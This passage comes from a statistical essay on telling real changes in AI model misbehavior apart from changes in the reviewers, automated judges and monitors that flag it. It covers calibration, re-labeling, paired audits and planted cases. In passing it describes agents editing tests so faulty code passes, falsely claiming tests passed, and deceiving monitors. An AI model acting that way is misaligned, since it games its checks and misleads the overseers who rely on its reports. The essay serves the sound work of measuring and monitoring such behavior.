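If the error rates haven't changed, D is zero and the correction works perfectly. If they have, the whole bias remains and is now larger, because J_old is below 1. In the earlier example of a reversed trend, misbehavior rises by half while sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%:

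| | Old version | New version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1.00% | 1.50% | +50% |
| Flag rate | 0.998% | 0.797% | −20% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 1.00% | 0.75% | −25% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 1.00% | 1.50% | +50% |

The transported correction makes the false improvement look slightly bigger. It could not have reversed the improvement, because subtracting the same f from both flag rates and dividing both by the same positive J never changes which version has the higher rate.

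The correction enlarges the bias more when reviewers are less accurate. With a J of 0.8, it enlarges the bias by a quarter. When false flags are rare, J is close to sensitivity, so the correction doubles the bias for a monitor that catches half of misbehavior. The correction can still be worthwhile if the real change is large and the bias is small, because constant error makes the change look smaller than it is and the correction removes that effect.

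### What happened in practice

Jiapeng Li tried transported calibration on his 20 pairs of successive coding agents. For each of three judges, he measured error rates on the older agent's patches and used them to correct the newer agent's score. The correction raised the average error in the measured difference between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

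The judges' low J, typically 0.19 to 0.38, explains part of this. The correction divides by J, so a low J enlarges random noise as well as bias, and the correction might have failed even if the judges had treated all the agents alike. Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on which agent wrote the patch. When the simulated judges had the same trouble with particular tasks as the real ones, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7. With the real judges, it multiplied the error by 5.2, more than in any of 200 simulations. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from error rates that differed between agents.

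In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to replace it with 0% or 100%. A developer that gets an impossible rate has a warning that the correction may be wrong. But the correction did almost as badly in the other comparisons, so a plausible rate doesn't mean the correction worked.

Correction may do less harm when the judge is better. On the part of the work that Claude Opus 5.5 completed, correction raised its average error from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On the web-browsing attempts, where the judges were also better, the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and 58% of comparisons got worse. When simulated judges had the same error rates for every agent, correction slightly reduced the average error. This matches the formula, which predicts that transported calibration helps when error rates are stable.

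In Fiedler's biology comparison, both judges wrongly ranked Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5, and correction with shared calibration widened the false gap from 12.7 to 33.0 points for one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 for the other. Both 95% intervals (−49.3 to −19.4 and −34.1 to −11.7) excluded zero and the true difference, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. The corrected figures match the uncorrected ones divided by each judge's J for Qwen. The intervals account for the limited number of calibration examples, but not for the possibility that the calibration was wrong for Gemma.

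On the math questions, where J had shown no clear sign of a problem, the correction roughly doubled one false gap, from 4.6 to 8.9 points, and widened the other from 3.8 to 5.7.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference in J with a confidence interval, before they trust shared calibration. He treats these figures as warnings rather than a pass mark. The advice is sensible, but it removes much of the reason for reusing old calibration, because a developer needs reference labels for some of the new version's outputs to check whether the old error rates still fit. With enough of those labels, the developer could measure the new error rates directly.

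Labeling data separately for each model doesn't make a nearly useless judge informative. When Fiedler applied the same formula with error rates measured separately for each model, the confident wrong answer in biology disappeared, but one of the intervals ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

### When the correction can travel

According to Lee and colleagues, a judge's error rates from one sample will work for another if its chance of flagging an output depends only on whether the output is really bad. This holds even if misbehavior is much more common in one of the samples. The researchers simulated a test sample in which half the answers were correct and calibration samples in which the share of correct answers ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased across that range, but several alternatives did not, including one that adds the judge's average error in the calibration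 sample to its score.

The share of bad outputs in a calibration set can differ from the share in traffic, which is very useful when misbehavior is rare. A developer can fill a tenth or even half of the set with bad outputs and still use the results to correct a flag rate from traffic where only 1% of outputs are bad. However, both the bad and the acceptable outputs in the set need to be as hard to recognize as those in the traffic.

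Lee and colleagues' test on real data gives weaker support for using one version's calibration for another. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, and the correction removed most of the judge's bias for all six models. But they drew each model's calibration examples at random from that model's own comparisons, so the errors in the calibration and test samples were bound to be similar. A developer can't assume the same for a new release.

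For errors that vary with a feature such as length, they suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. This would remove the bias if a new model writes longer answers but the judge's error rate on long answers hasn't changed.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, develop this idea much further. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates how people would rank a new model when only AI judges have compared its answers with those of older models. It first learns from older models, which both people and judges have compared. For each judge, it estimates two things: how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality that people recognize, and how much the judge favors answers with particular features. In simplified form:

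log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = c × (human score of A − human score of B) + (bias toward A's features − bias toward B's features)

ANCHOR then assumes that c and the biases are the same for the new model and estimates that model's human score from the judges' choices. The new model's answers can have a different mix of features from the old ones, as long as the old data include similar answers. The method also adjusts for errors in the estimates from older models.

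Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, treating each in turn as new and hiding its human votes. ANCHOR's typical error in estimating the human score was 0.182, compared with 0.287 for a method that pooled human and AI judgments as if they were interchangeable. On average, ANCHOR placed the new model 0.55 positions from its place in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the best of the other methods.

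Its 95% confidence intervals seem too narrow, since they included the human reference score for only 14 of the 20 models. Some of the misses may be due to uncertainty in the human scores, which the intervals leave out.

ANCHOR ranks models by preference and doesn't estimate how often they misbehave, but a similar method might correct for some kinds of reviewer error. OpenAI found that much of the loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra came from shorter reasoning, and length is easy to record. A developer could measure a monitor's sensitivity at each reasoning length on older models, then adjust for the new model's shorter reasoning.

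Error that depends on something nobody has recorded is much harder to correct. In one simulation by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, judges had a preference for length that the method didn't include, and it put new models in the wrong positions even though it got their order largely right. With deception, the missing feature may be how convincing the lie is, and a monitor that could measure that reliably would probably have caught the lie. The researchers suggest estimating how large an unrecorded preference would have to be to reverse a comparison, and using some human judgments of the new model to narrow the range.

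## How does re-labeling old samples separate a reviewer change from a model change?

A calibration set can show that reviewers have changed, but not how much of a particular trend the change explains. To find out, a developer can have its current reviewers relabel the old version's outputs. Like Yitao Li's calibration items, these outputs haven't changed, so any difference in flags must come from the reviewers or from chance. The current reviewers also label the new version's outputs, so the developer can compare the two versions using labels from the same panel.

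### Splitting a one-point decline

Suppose a developer has 2,000 outputs from each version. It keeps the same rubric but replaces its whole panel between the two releases:

| | Old version's outputs | New version's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel | 60 flags (3.0%) | – |
| New panel | 42 flags (2.1%) | 40 flags (2.0%) |

On the original labels, the flag rate fell from 3.0% to 2.0%. But the new panel flags only 2.1% of the old outputs, so 0.9 points of the decline come from the panel and 0.1 from the model:

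total change = (new panel on new outputs − new panel on old outputs) + (new panel on old outputs − old panel on old outputs)

−1.0 = (2.0 − 2.1) + (2.1 − 3.0)

The panels might differ by more or less than 0.9 points on the new version's outputs. Measuring that difference would require the old panel to label those outputs. The old panel is usually no longer available, although an old automated judge may be.

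The developer should remove dates and version names and mix the old and new outputs in random order. Reviewers who know that an output came from an older model may expect it to be worse. Their idea of misbehavior can also shift with how much of it they see, so labeling the versions in separate batches could create a false difference between them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. Because the examples came in random order, a shift like this affects every group of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves.

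Sampling error is large in the developer's example. The 0.1-point fall that seems to come from the model has a 95% confidence interval from a 1.0-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. The developer would need more than 300,000 outputs from each version to reliably detect a real change of 0.1 points.

The estimate of the panel's effect is more precise because both panels labeled the same outputs, and its precision depends on how many of the same outputs they flagged. If both panels flagged the same 35 outputs, the old panel alone flagged another 25 and the new panel alone flagged another 7. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.002 on McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements), and the interval for the panel's effect runs from −1.45 to −0.35 points. If they flagged only 20 of the same outputs, the interval widens to between −1.67 and −0.13 points.

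So the developer has good evidence that its panel changed, but very little evidence about whether its model did. It should withdraw the claim of improvement, but it can't say that the model stayed the same.

When there are several releases, the current panel should re-label samples from all of them. If each panel re-labels only its predecessor's sample, the developer has to add up the estimated effects of the panel changes, and their random errors accumulate. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.28 points, as in the first case above, the total after four panel changes has a standard error of 0.56 points.

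### Unchanged models and harsher voters

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives the best evidence that people's standards for AI outputs change enough to matter. It studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or reject both answers as bad. The share of votes rejecting both averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

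Voters wrote their own prompts, so they weren't judging identical answers, and harder prompts could explain part of the rise. Adjusting for the prompts' language, difficulty and length lowered the rise only to 1.57 points a month. Individual voters, whom the site identifies by network address, became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, so the standard would have changed with either the same reviewers or new ones.

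The drift hid a lot of progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But voters rejected both answers slightly more often at the end (20.6%) than at the start (19.4%).

When voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. This supports mixing old and new outputs, because the comparisons people make at a single time seem more reliable than their absolute standards over time.

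The drift was also similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. For 18 frequently judged models, this cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer that still runs an old model could do something similar by having reviewers label fresh outputs from it alongside the new model's. Chen and colleagues note that re-labeling saved prompts and answers would be a stricter check, because the task would stay fixed too.

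Re-labeling can sometimes be replaced by comparing reviewers who worked on the same batches. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May. A second reviewer, who was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, then took about half of each batch, and the trend in raw scores flattened. Zhang and Esposito estimated the second reviewer's strictness from the batches that both had worked on. After they adjusted for it, the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

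This adjustment works without re-labeling because the first reviewer scored recordings from every batch, which links the early batches to the late ones. It also requires that neither reviewer gets the harder recordings in a batch and that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. The last condition is doubtful over five months, given what happened on Chatbot Arena. If the first reviewer had become more lenient, that would look like improvement by the agent in the adjusted trend. Having her score some of the March recordings again in August would have tested this. Support tickets about interviews also fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which makes the improvement more believable.

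### Why re-reading only the flags misleads

Re-labeling 2,000 outputs to check 60 flags can seem wasteful, so a developer might have the new panel read only the outputs that the old panel flagged. Flags will then fall even if the panels are equally good. Suppose 1% of 100,000 outputs are misbehavior, and two panels read them independently, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 0.2%:

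| First panel's label | Outputs | Second panel's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 998 | 640 |
| Pass | 99,002 | 358 |
| Total | 100,000 | 998 |

The second panel flags only 64% of the outputs that the first panel flagged, because it misses a fifth of the 800 real cases among them and repeats almost none of the 198 false flags. It still flags about as many outputs in total, because among the outputs that the first panel passed, it catches 160 of the 200 real cases and raises about 198 new false flags.

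A developer that never looked at the passed outputs would conclude that the new panel was 36% more lenient. If the developer then lowered the old version's flag rate from 0.998% to 0.640% to compensate, a new version that misbehaved as often as the old one would appear 56% worse.

The same person can label the same item differently on different occasions. The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* unknowingly labeled 80 items twice, and one changed 19 labels while the other changed 13. One of them labeled three items annoying only the second time and four only the first time. Re-labeling only the items this annotator first found annoying would have missed the three that were added later.

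Real panels' errors aren't independent, because some lies fool nearly all reviewers. A second panel would therefore probably repeat more than 64% of the first panel's flags, and the developer can't calculate the actual figure from error rates alone.

The solution is to re-label some outputs from both groups and weight the results by the size of each group:

re-labeled flag rate = (share first flagged × share of those flagged again) + (share first passed × share of those now flagged)

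In the table, this gives 0.998% × 64.2% + 99.002% × 0.361%, which is 0.998% again.

Most of the new labels should go to outputs that the original reviewers passed. If the new panel reads 500 flagged outputs and 2,000 passed ones, it will flag only about seven of the passed ones, and each of those seven represents about 50 outputs. The estimated flag rate is then uncertain by about 0.26 percentage points either way, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passed group. The most efficient split in this example is about twelve passed outputs for each flagged one, but even with that split, reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 points takes about 16,000 labels.

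### How testing organizations choose what to re-score

Educational testers face the same problem when they reuse a question that needs a written answer, because this year's raters may be stricter than the previous ones. In *trend scoring*, the current raters score a sample of the earlier answers again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organization ETS, describes the usual ways to choose the sample. A *balanced* design takes equal numbers of answers from each original score, a *proportional* design takes them in proportion to how common each score was, and a mixed design combines the two. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US survey of what students know, uses a mixed design, partly so that raters see enough answers with rare scores to diagnose mistakes. A developer has the same reason to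 include extra flagged outputs when re-labeling old samples.

The choice of sample affects the usual statistics even when scoring hasn't changed. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example with two possible scores. In every row below, raters repeat the higher score for 90% of the answers that first received it and the lower score for 60% of the answers that first received that. Only the sample differs:

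| Share of sample with the higher score at first | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original scoring | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |

Researchers often prefer kappa because it measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Here the two statistics move in opposite directions, so someone comparing them with last year's figures could find evidence that the same raters got better or worse at scoring, depending on the statistic.

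Average scores can also wrongly suggest that raters have become more lenient. In a balanced sample, half of the answers start with the higher score, but the same raters would give it to 65% of them the second time (half of 90% plus half of 40%).

McClellan and colleagues found one statistic, the odds ratio, that the choice of sample doesn't affect. It is the odds that an answer that had the higher score gets it again, divided by the odds that any other answer gets it for the first time. It is 13.5 in every row of the table. But the odds ratio is a poor test for strictness because it measures association rather than agreement. If stricter raters gave the higher score to 60% of the answers that had it before and only 10% of the others, the odds ratio would still be 13.5.

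Weighting the sample back to the original proportions partly fixes the problem. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found that this makes exact agreement and the *t*-statistic correct on average, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. They point out that the problem also arises when one scoring engine checks a sample chosen using another engine's scores, so it also applies to automated judges.

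In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, the paired *t*-test was reliable only with proportional samples. It gave far too many false alarms with balanced samples and usually too many with mixed ones. The test that worked with every design uses answers that the original raters scored twice at the time. It groups these answers by first score, compares the original raters' second scores with the current raters' scores within each group, and combines the results. Normal inconsistency affects both sets of scores, so a difference between them points to drift. This test gave false alarms about 2% of the time on average. Its best version detected 79% of the simulated scoring changes, averaged over small and large changes and samples of 50 to 1,000 answers.

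A developer could use the same idea. If a second reviewer on the old panel agreed with 70% of its flags, and the new panel agrees with only 50% of them, the new panel is probably more lenient on those outputs. The developer would make the same comparison for outputs the old panel passed. This works only if the old panel labeled some outputs of both kinds twice, which the developer must arrange before the panel disbands. The simulated scores were also much more common than misbehavior usually is, so the test would need far more passed outputs than these samples contained.

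In this section's first example, the new panel re-labeled every old output, so the developer can compare the two totals directly and doesn't need double labels.

### Old biopsies and new scores

In 2005, the urologist Peter Albertsen and colleagues showed that re-reading old samples can remove most of an apparent improvement in survival. Doctors had reported that men with prostate cancer were living longer than men with similar tumors a decade earlier. Better treatment could explain this, but so could a change in how pathologists graded the tumors.

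Pathologists grade prostate tumors with the Gleason score. They rate the most common pattern in the tissue from 1 to 5 for how aggressive it looks, rate the rest the same way, and add the two numbers (Condon, 2005, *Study Reviews Prostate Screening*). Albertsen's team collected the original slides and scores of 1,858 men who had biopsies in Connecticut and Rhode Island between 1990 and 1992. A pathologist with expertise in prostate cancer scored the slides again in 2002–2004 without knowing the original scores.

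The new score was higher for 55% of the specimens, and the average rose from 5.95 to 6.8. After adjustment for the severity of the men's tumors, the death rate was 2.08 per 100 person-years with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, which is 28% lower. Because both calculations used the same men and the same deaths, the whole difference came from the grading.

It may seem strange that stricter grading makes survival look better. Suppose 200 men have low or high scores, and a stricter pathologist moves 40 of them from the low group to the high group:

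| | Deaths among men with low scores | Deaths among men with high scores | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grading | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 200 |
| Stricter grading | 2 of 60 (3%) | 58 of 140 (41%) | 60 of 200 |

The 40 men were at higher risk than the other men with low scores but at lower risk than the men who already had high scores. Moving them therefore lowers the death rate in both groups. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The same thing could happen when AI developers grade misbehavior by severity. If reviewers began to grade borderline incidents as serious, the share of incidents that lead to real damage would fall in both the serious and minor groups.

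In Urology Times' *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen said that anyone comparing current patients with past ones "should have the old slides re-read because the yardstick has changed".

A single pathologist did the re-reading, so some of the shift could reflect that person's own strictness, but other studies make a wider change more likely. *Low-risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four studies in which pathologists re-read old slides, including Albertsen's, and all four found that scores had risen. In one, two pathologists re-read their own slides from about a decade earlier without seeing their original diagnoses. They raised the score of 8 of 23 biopsies and lowered 2. The sample is small, but it suggests that individual pathologists' standards can change, not just the profession's as new members join.

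Some of the shift in other studies came from changes to the written rules. Semsarian and colleagues note that expert conferences in 2005 and 2014 widened the definition of one of the more aggressive patterns. Those changes came after Albertsen's re-reading, so they can't explain his result. When the rules have changed, re-labeling combines the effect of the new rules with the effect of the new readers. Separating the two requires labeling the samples under both the old and new rules.

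### Lost records and hindsight

Albertsen's team had the original slides, but AI developers may not have the original conversations. Users delete them, companies often keep them only for a limited time, and privacy rules may prevent human reviewers from reading them. Those that remain may be unusual. If a developer keeps flagged conversations for investigation and deletes the rest, the new panel can re-read only the flagged ones, which creates the error described above. The developer can avoid this by getting permission to keep a random sample and setting it aside when the first panel labels it. If some of that sample later disappears, the developer should compare the two panels only on the conversations that remain.

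The records also need to be complete. An agent's claim that its tests passed is hard to check without a log of its commands. If the log has since been lost, the new panel may pass an output that the old panel rightly flagged. The developer would then think the new panel is more lenient than it is, and would undercount misbehavior in the old version, which would make the new version look worse by comparison.

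Hindsight has the opposite effect. Suppose that after the old version's release, researchers discover that agents sometimes edit a test so that faulty code will pass it. The new panel will catch cases of this in the old outputs that the old panel missed. If the new version misbehaves in a way that nobody has discovered yet, the panel will miss it, and the new version will look better than it is. Hiding the dates doesn't help, because the reviewers still know more about the old version's failures. The developer could re-label both samples a year or two later, when people know more about the new version's failures, but by then the result may be too late to affect any decision about that version.

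A shared panel, like a shared judge, may catch a smaller share of the new version's misbehavior than of the old version's, even with complete records and no hindsight. In the first example, the new panel might have made no false flags but caught 70% of the old version's misbehavior and only 60% of the new version's. If so, misbehavior rose by 11% even though flags fell by 5%.

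## How should two versions be audited when reviewer error may differ?

A paired audit can show whether a shared panel misses more of the new version's misbehavior, because it provides reference labels for both versions' outputs on the same tasks. A full audit goes like this:

1. Fix the rubric, and decide how large a change would matter, before anyone sees results.
2. Draw tasks at random from the kind of work the claim is about. Run both versions on the same tasks with the same tools, and keep complete logs.
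3. Remove version names and dates, and shuffle the outputs together.
4. Have the same reviewers, human or automated, label all the outputs in the same period.
5. From each version, pick random samples of flagged and passed outputs, and get reference labels for them from experts who haven't seen the first labels.
6. Use the reference labels to correct each version's flag rate, and calculate the change with a confidence interval.

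Auditing both versions on the same tasks takes fewer labels than giving each version different tasks, provided their results are positively correlated. In the coding data that Jiapeng Li analyzed, successive versions tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with a typical correlation of 0.61. A correlation that high reduces the number of labels needed by roughly 60%.

The experts in step 5 need an advantage over the ordinary reviewers, such as more time or the ability to run the code. Otherwise, both groups may miss the same subtle failures. The experts' mistakes matter most if they differ between versions, because the audit would then count that difference as a change in the reviewers' accuracy.

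Second opinions are most useful where the reference label and the reviewers disagree. When GPT-5.5 checked Li's reference labels, which came from software tests, it disputed 49% of the passing results for patches that most judges had rejected, but only about 3% of results where all the judges agreed with the tests. GPT-5.5 may be wrong about many of the labels it disputed.

### Correcting the flag rate with a small audit

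*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines many cheap labels with a few good ones. An automated judge labels every output, and experts label a random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's flag rate is from the true rate, and the developer subtracts that error:

estimated true rate = flag rate − (false flags in the sample − misses in the sample) / outputs in the sample

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 outputs from each version, and experts check 500 of each:

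| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 12% | 8% |
| False flags in the sample | 15 | 5 |
| Misses in the sample | 10 | 20 |
| Correction | −1 point | +3 points |
| Estimated true rate | 11% | 11% |

The judge reports a fall of four points, but the audit finds no change, give or take about 2.9 points. With the experts' labels alone, the margin would be about 3.9 points, so the judge's labels do help. (Both margins treat the two samples as unrelated.)

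PPI corrects each version separately, so the judge doesn't have to err equally often on both. The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random. If experts check a larger share of flagged outputs than of passed ones, they have to weight the results, as they do when re-labeling.

The Rogan–Gladen correction could use the same labels, with separate error rates for each version. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its estimates vary more than PPI's in large samples. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which enlarges random error. For the old version above, the standard error would be about 1.3 points with Rogan–Gladen and 1.1 with PPI.

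A poor judge can make PPI less precise than the experts' labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

estimated true rate = misbehavior rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate among all outputs − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

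### How much does the judge save?

Li simulated paired audits on his 20 pairs of successive coding agents. Each audit drew between 20 and 160 tasks, used the test results for both versions as reference labels, and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between the versions. With 80 tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference in 94.1% of comparisons, close to the intended 95%, while intervals based only on the judge's labels contained it in 80.0%. In the customer-service data, judge-only intervals contained the true difference in 75% of comparisons for airline tasks and 50% for retail.

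The judge saved very few labels, though. With 80 tasks, the average interval was 14.9 points wide using the test results alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++, about 5% narrower. Ordinary PPI widened it to 19.8 points. The saving was larger, at 13%, for web-browsing agents, where the judges were more accurate.

The overlap between versions makes paired audits efficient, but it also explains why the judge helps so little. The judge has to recognize the tasks where the outcomes differ, and overlap leaves fewer of them. The typical correlation between the judged difference and the real one was only 0.21.

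Even a good audit may be too small to settle a close comparison. Li calculates that if two versions have different outcomes on a quarter of tasks, reliably detecting a five-point difference in their performance on future tasks takes about 778 labeled tasks. A judge as informative as the typical one in the web-browsing data would reduce this to 613. He recommends using judges mainly to decide which comparisons to audit. That seems right, given how little they add during the audit itself.

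### Why rare misbehavior needs so many outputs

By the same formula, detecting a fall in misbehavior from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 tasks with reference labels for both versions, assuming the versions misbehave on unrelated tasks. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum for trustworthy intervals, but that is far too few here because a sample of 40 would probably contain no misbehavior, and the formula would then not show how much the judge had missed.

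Measuring sensitivity is harder still, because only real misbehavior provides any information about it. If sensitivity is near 60%, estimating it to within ten points with 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

confirmed cases per version. At a true rate of 1%, a random sample would need about 9,200 outputs to contain that many cases. At 0.1%, it would need about 92,000, and the experts would have to read all of them.

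Even with 92 cases per version, if reviewers caught 60% of the cases from each, their true sensitivity for the new version could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% lower to 27% higher than for the old one.

False flags take much less expert work to measure, because experts only have to read what reviewers flagged. Crayton estimates that distinguishing a false-flag rate of about 20% from one of about 30% takes about 292 acceptable outputs per condition. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.6% takes about 3,900 per version, but reviewers would wrongly flag only about 8 outputs from one version and 23 from the other. OpenAI's monitor raised 107 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra together, so experts could read every one and replace the guesses about false flags in the earlier break-even calculation with counts.

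The misses would be among the roughly 54,000 other outputs from each model. If experts read 2,000 of Sol's and found no serious misbehavior, the rate among the rest could still be as high as 0.15%. That would be about 81 missed cases, more than the 73 the monitor flagged.

### Searching where misses are likely

Auditors can sample the more suspicious passed outputs at a higher rate, a method called *importance sampling*. Each output has a known chance of selection, and auditors weight each case of misbehavior they find by one divided by that chance. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses variants of this method to estimate how many videos break its rules.

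Suppose reviewers passed 100,000 outputs from each version and missed 100 cases in each. Experts can read 4,000 outputs per version. A monitor gives every output a suspicion score, and the experts read the 2,000 most suspicious and a random 2,000 of the rest. The old version has 80 of its missed cases in the suspicious group, but the new version has only 20:

| Outputs read | Cases found | Typical error in the estimated total |
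|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at random, either version | about 4 | 49 |
| Half from the suspicious group, old version | about 80 | 31 |
| Half from the suspicious group, new version | about 22 | 62 |

For the old version, the experts find twenty times as many cases, but the error falls by only about a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 98,000 outputs, where each case the experts find counts as 49. For the new version, importance sampling does worse than a random sample. It is least precise when misbehavior no longer looks suspicious, which is the change the audit is meant to detect. It doesn't create a false trend, though, because its estimates are still right on average.

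That holds only if every output has some chance of selection. If the experts read only the suspicious group, they would find 80 misses in the old version and 20 in the new one, and might conclude that reviewers had improved. The weights also matter. Crayton's automated pipeline had an F1 of 0.916 in a balanced sample but 0.669 in a sample that deliberately included many difficult responses. The second figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of the pipeline's accuracy on ordinary responses.

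*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, combining importance sampling with sampling from separate groups gives a lower average squared error than either method alone. The combined method is designed for very low error rates and doesn't need well-calibrated scores, but the paper identifies situations where it offers little benefit. In Li's coding data, choosing more tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help. Intervals averaged 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for PPI++ with a random sample.

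### Planting misbehavior

Auditors can avoid the search by creating misbehavior themselves, mixing it with ordinary outputs and counting how much of it reviewers flag. This makes it easy to get 92 cases per version. The cases should vary in subtlety. They should also come from the version under test, because otherwise auditors can't tell whether the new version's style makes misbehavior harder to notice. Auditors can, for example, instruct that version to misbehave or edit its real outputs.

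Suppose an audit with planted cases gives these results:

| | Caught, old version | Caught, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 95% | 94% |
| Moderate | 70% | 55% |
| Subtle | 30% | 20% |

If 60% of each version's real misbehavior is blatant, 30% moderate and 10% subtle, the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 81% on the old version to 75% on the new one. If instead only 20% of the new version's misbehavior is blatant and half is subtle, sensitivity on that version is 45%. Planted cases can show the drop to 75%, which comes from how each version writes, but not the further drop to 45%, because nobody knows how subtle the new version's real misbehavior is. The few real cases that a random audit finds give some idea of this.

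Planted misbehavior may also differ from real misbehavior in ways the grades don't capture, as with Wen and colleagues' probe for flawed programs. Recorded incidents are more realistic but, like past flags in a calibration set, leave out any misbehavior that nobody noticed.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the tests of its internal monitoring system, along with audits of current internal traffic. This combination is sensible because the incidents and simulated attacks provide enough cases to measure sensitivity, and the audits can find kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to plant.

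### Reporting a range

When an audit can't estimate sensitivity precisely, a developer can report the trend for a range of plausible values. Suppose experts have read all the flags and confirmed misbehavior in 0.8% of the old version's outputs and 0.6% of the new version's. Dividing each of these rates by sensitivity gives the true rate. If sensitivity was between 70% and 90% for the old version, its true rate was between 0.89% and 1.14%. If sensitivity was between 50% and 90% for the new version, its true rate was between 0.67% and 1.20%. Misbehavior could therefore have fallen by as much as 42% or risen by as much as 35%.

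The wide range shows that the direction of the trend is unknown, which a single figure of −25% would hide. The limits of the range need justification, which could come from planted cases or earlier audits. A developer that chose a narrow range for convenience would be assuming a result that the audit had not established.

Crayton reports ranges of this kind for errors in the reference labels, assuming that the measured rate under each prompt could be wrong by up to five points. Only the largest of his three differences, 16.7 points, kept its direction. He also counted how many of the 600 labels behind each difference would have to change to erase it. Seven changes would erase the smallest difference, 2.3 points, and 50 would erase the largest. Counts like these are easy to publish and understand.

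### Can a statistical model separate reviewers from versions?

Developers often have labels from several reviewers, each of whom has seen some of each version's outputs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, show how to analyze such data with a single regression model. Adapted from their 1-to-10 scores to flags, the model is:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + reviewer effect + version effect + reviewer-by-version effect

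The reviewer effect measures how strict a reviewer is in general, and the version effect measures how often reviewers flag a version on average. The last term measures whether a reviewer is unusually strict or lenient toward a particular version, which is how differential error would appear.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the statistical model with simulated scores from a human expert and two automated judges, each built on one of the two AI models under test. The statistical model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions about the likely size of each effect and gives a range of plausible values for each one. Each judge seemed to favor the AI model it was built on, but the ranges overlapped enough that more data would have been needed to be sure.

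The statistical model can't separate the effects of version and panel if the old panel labeled only the old version and the new panel labeled only the new one. A fall in flags from 3% to 2% would fit a change in the version, the panel or any mixture of the two equally well. With the same prior for both effects and no reviewer-by-version term, the software would still attribute half of the fall in log-odds to each. That split would come entirely from the priors, and the uncertainty would stay large however many outputs the panels labeled.

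If both panels label both versions, the model can estimate how their labels differ, but it can't tell which panel is right:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' flag rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Automated judge's flag rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

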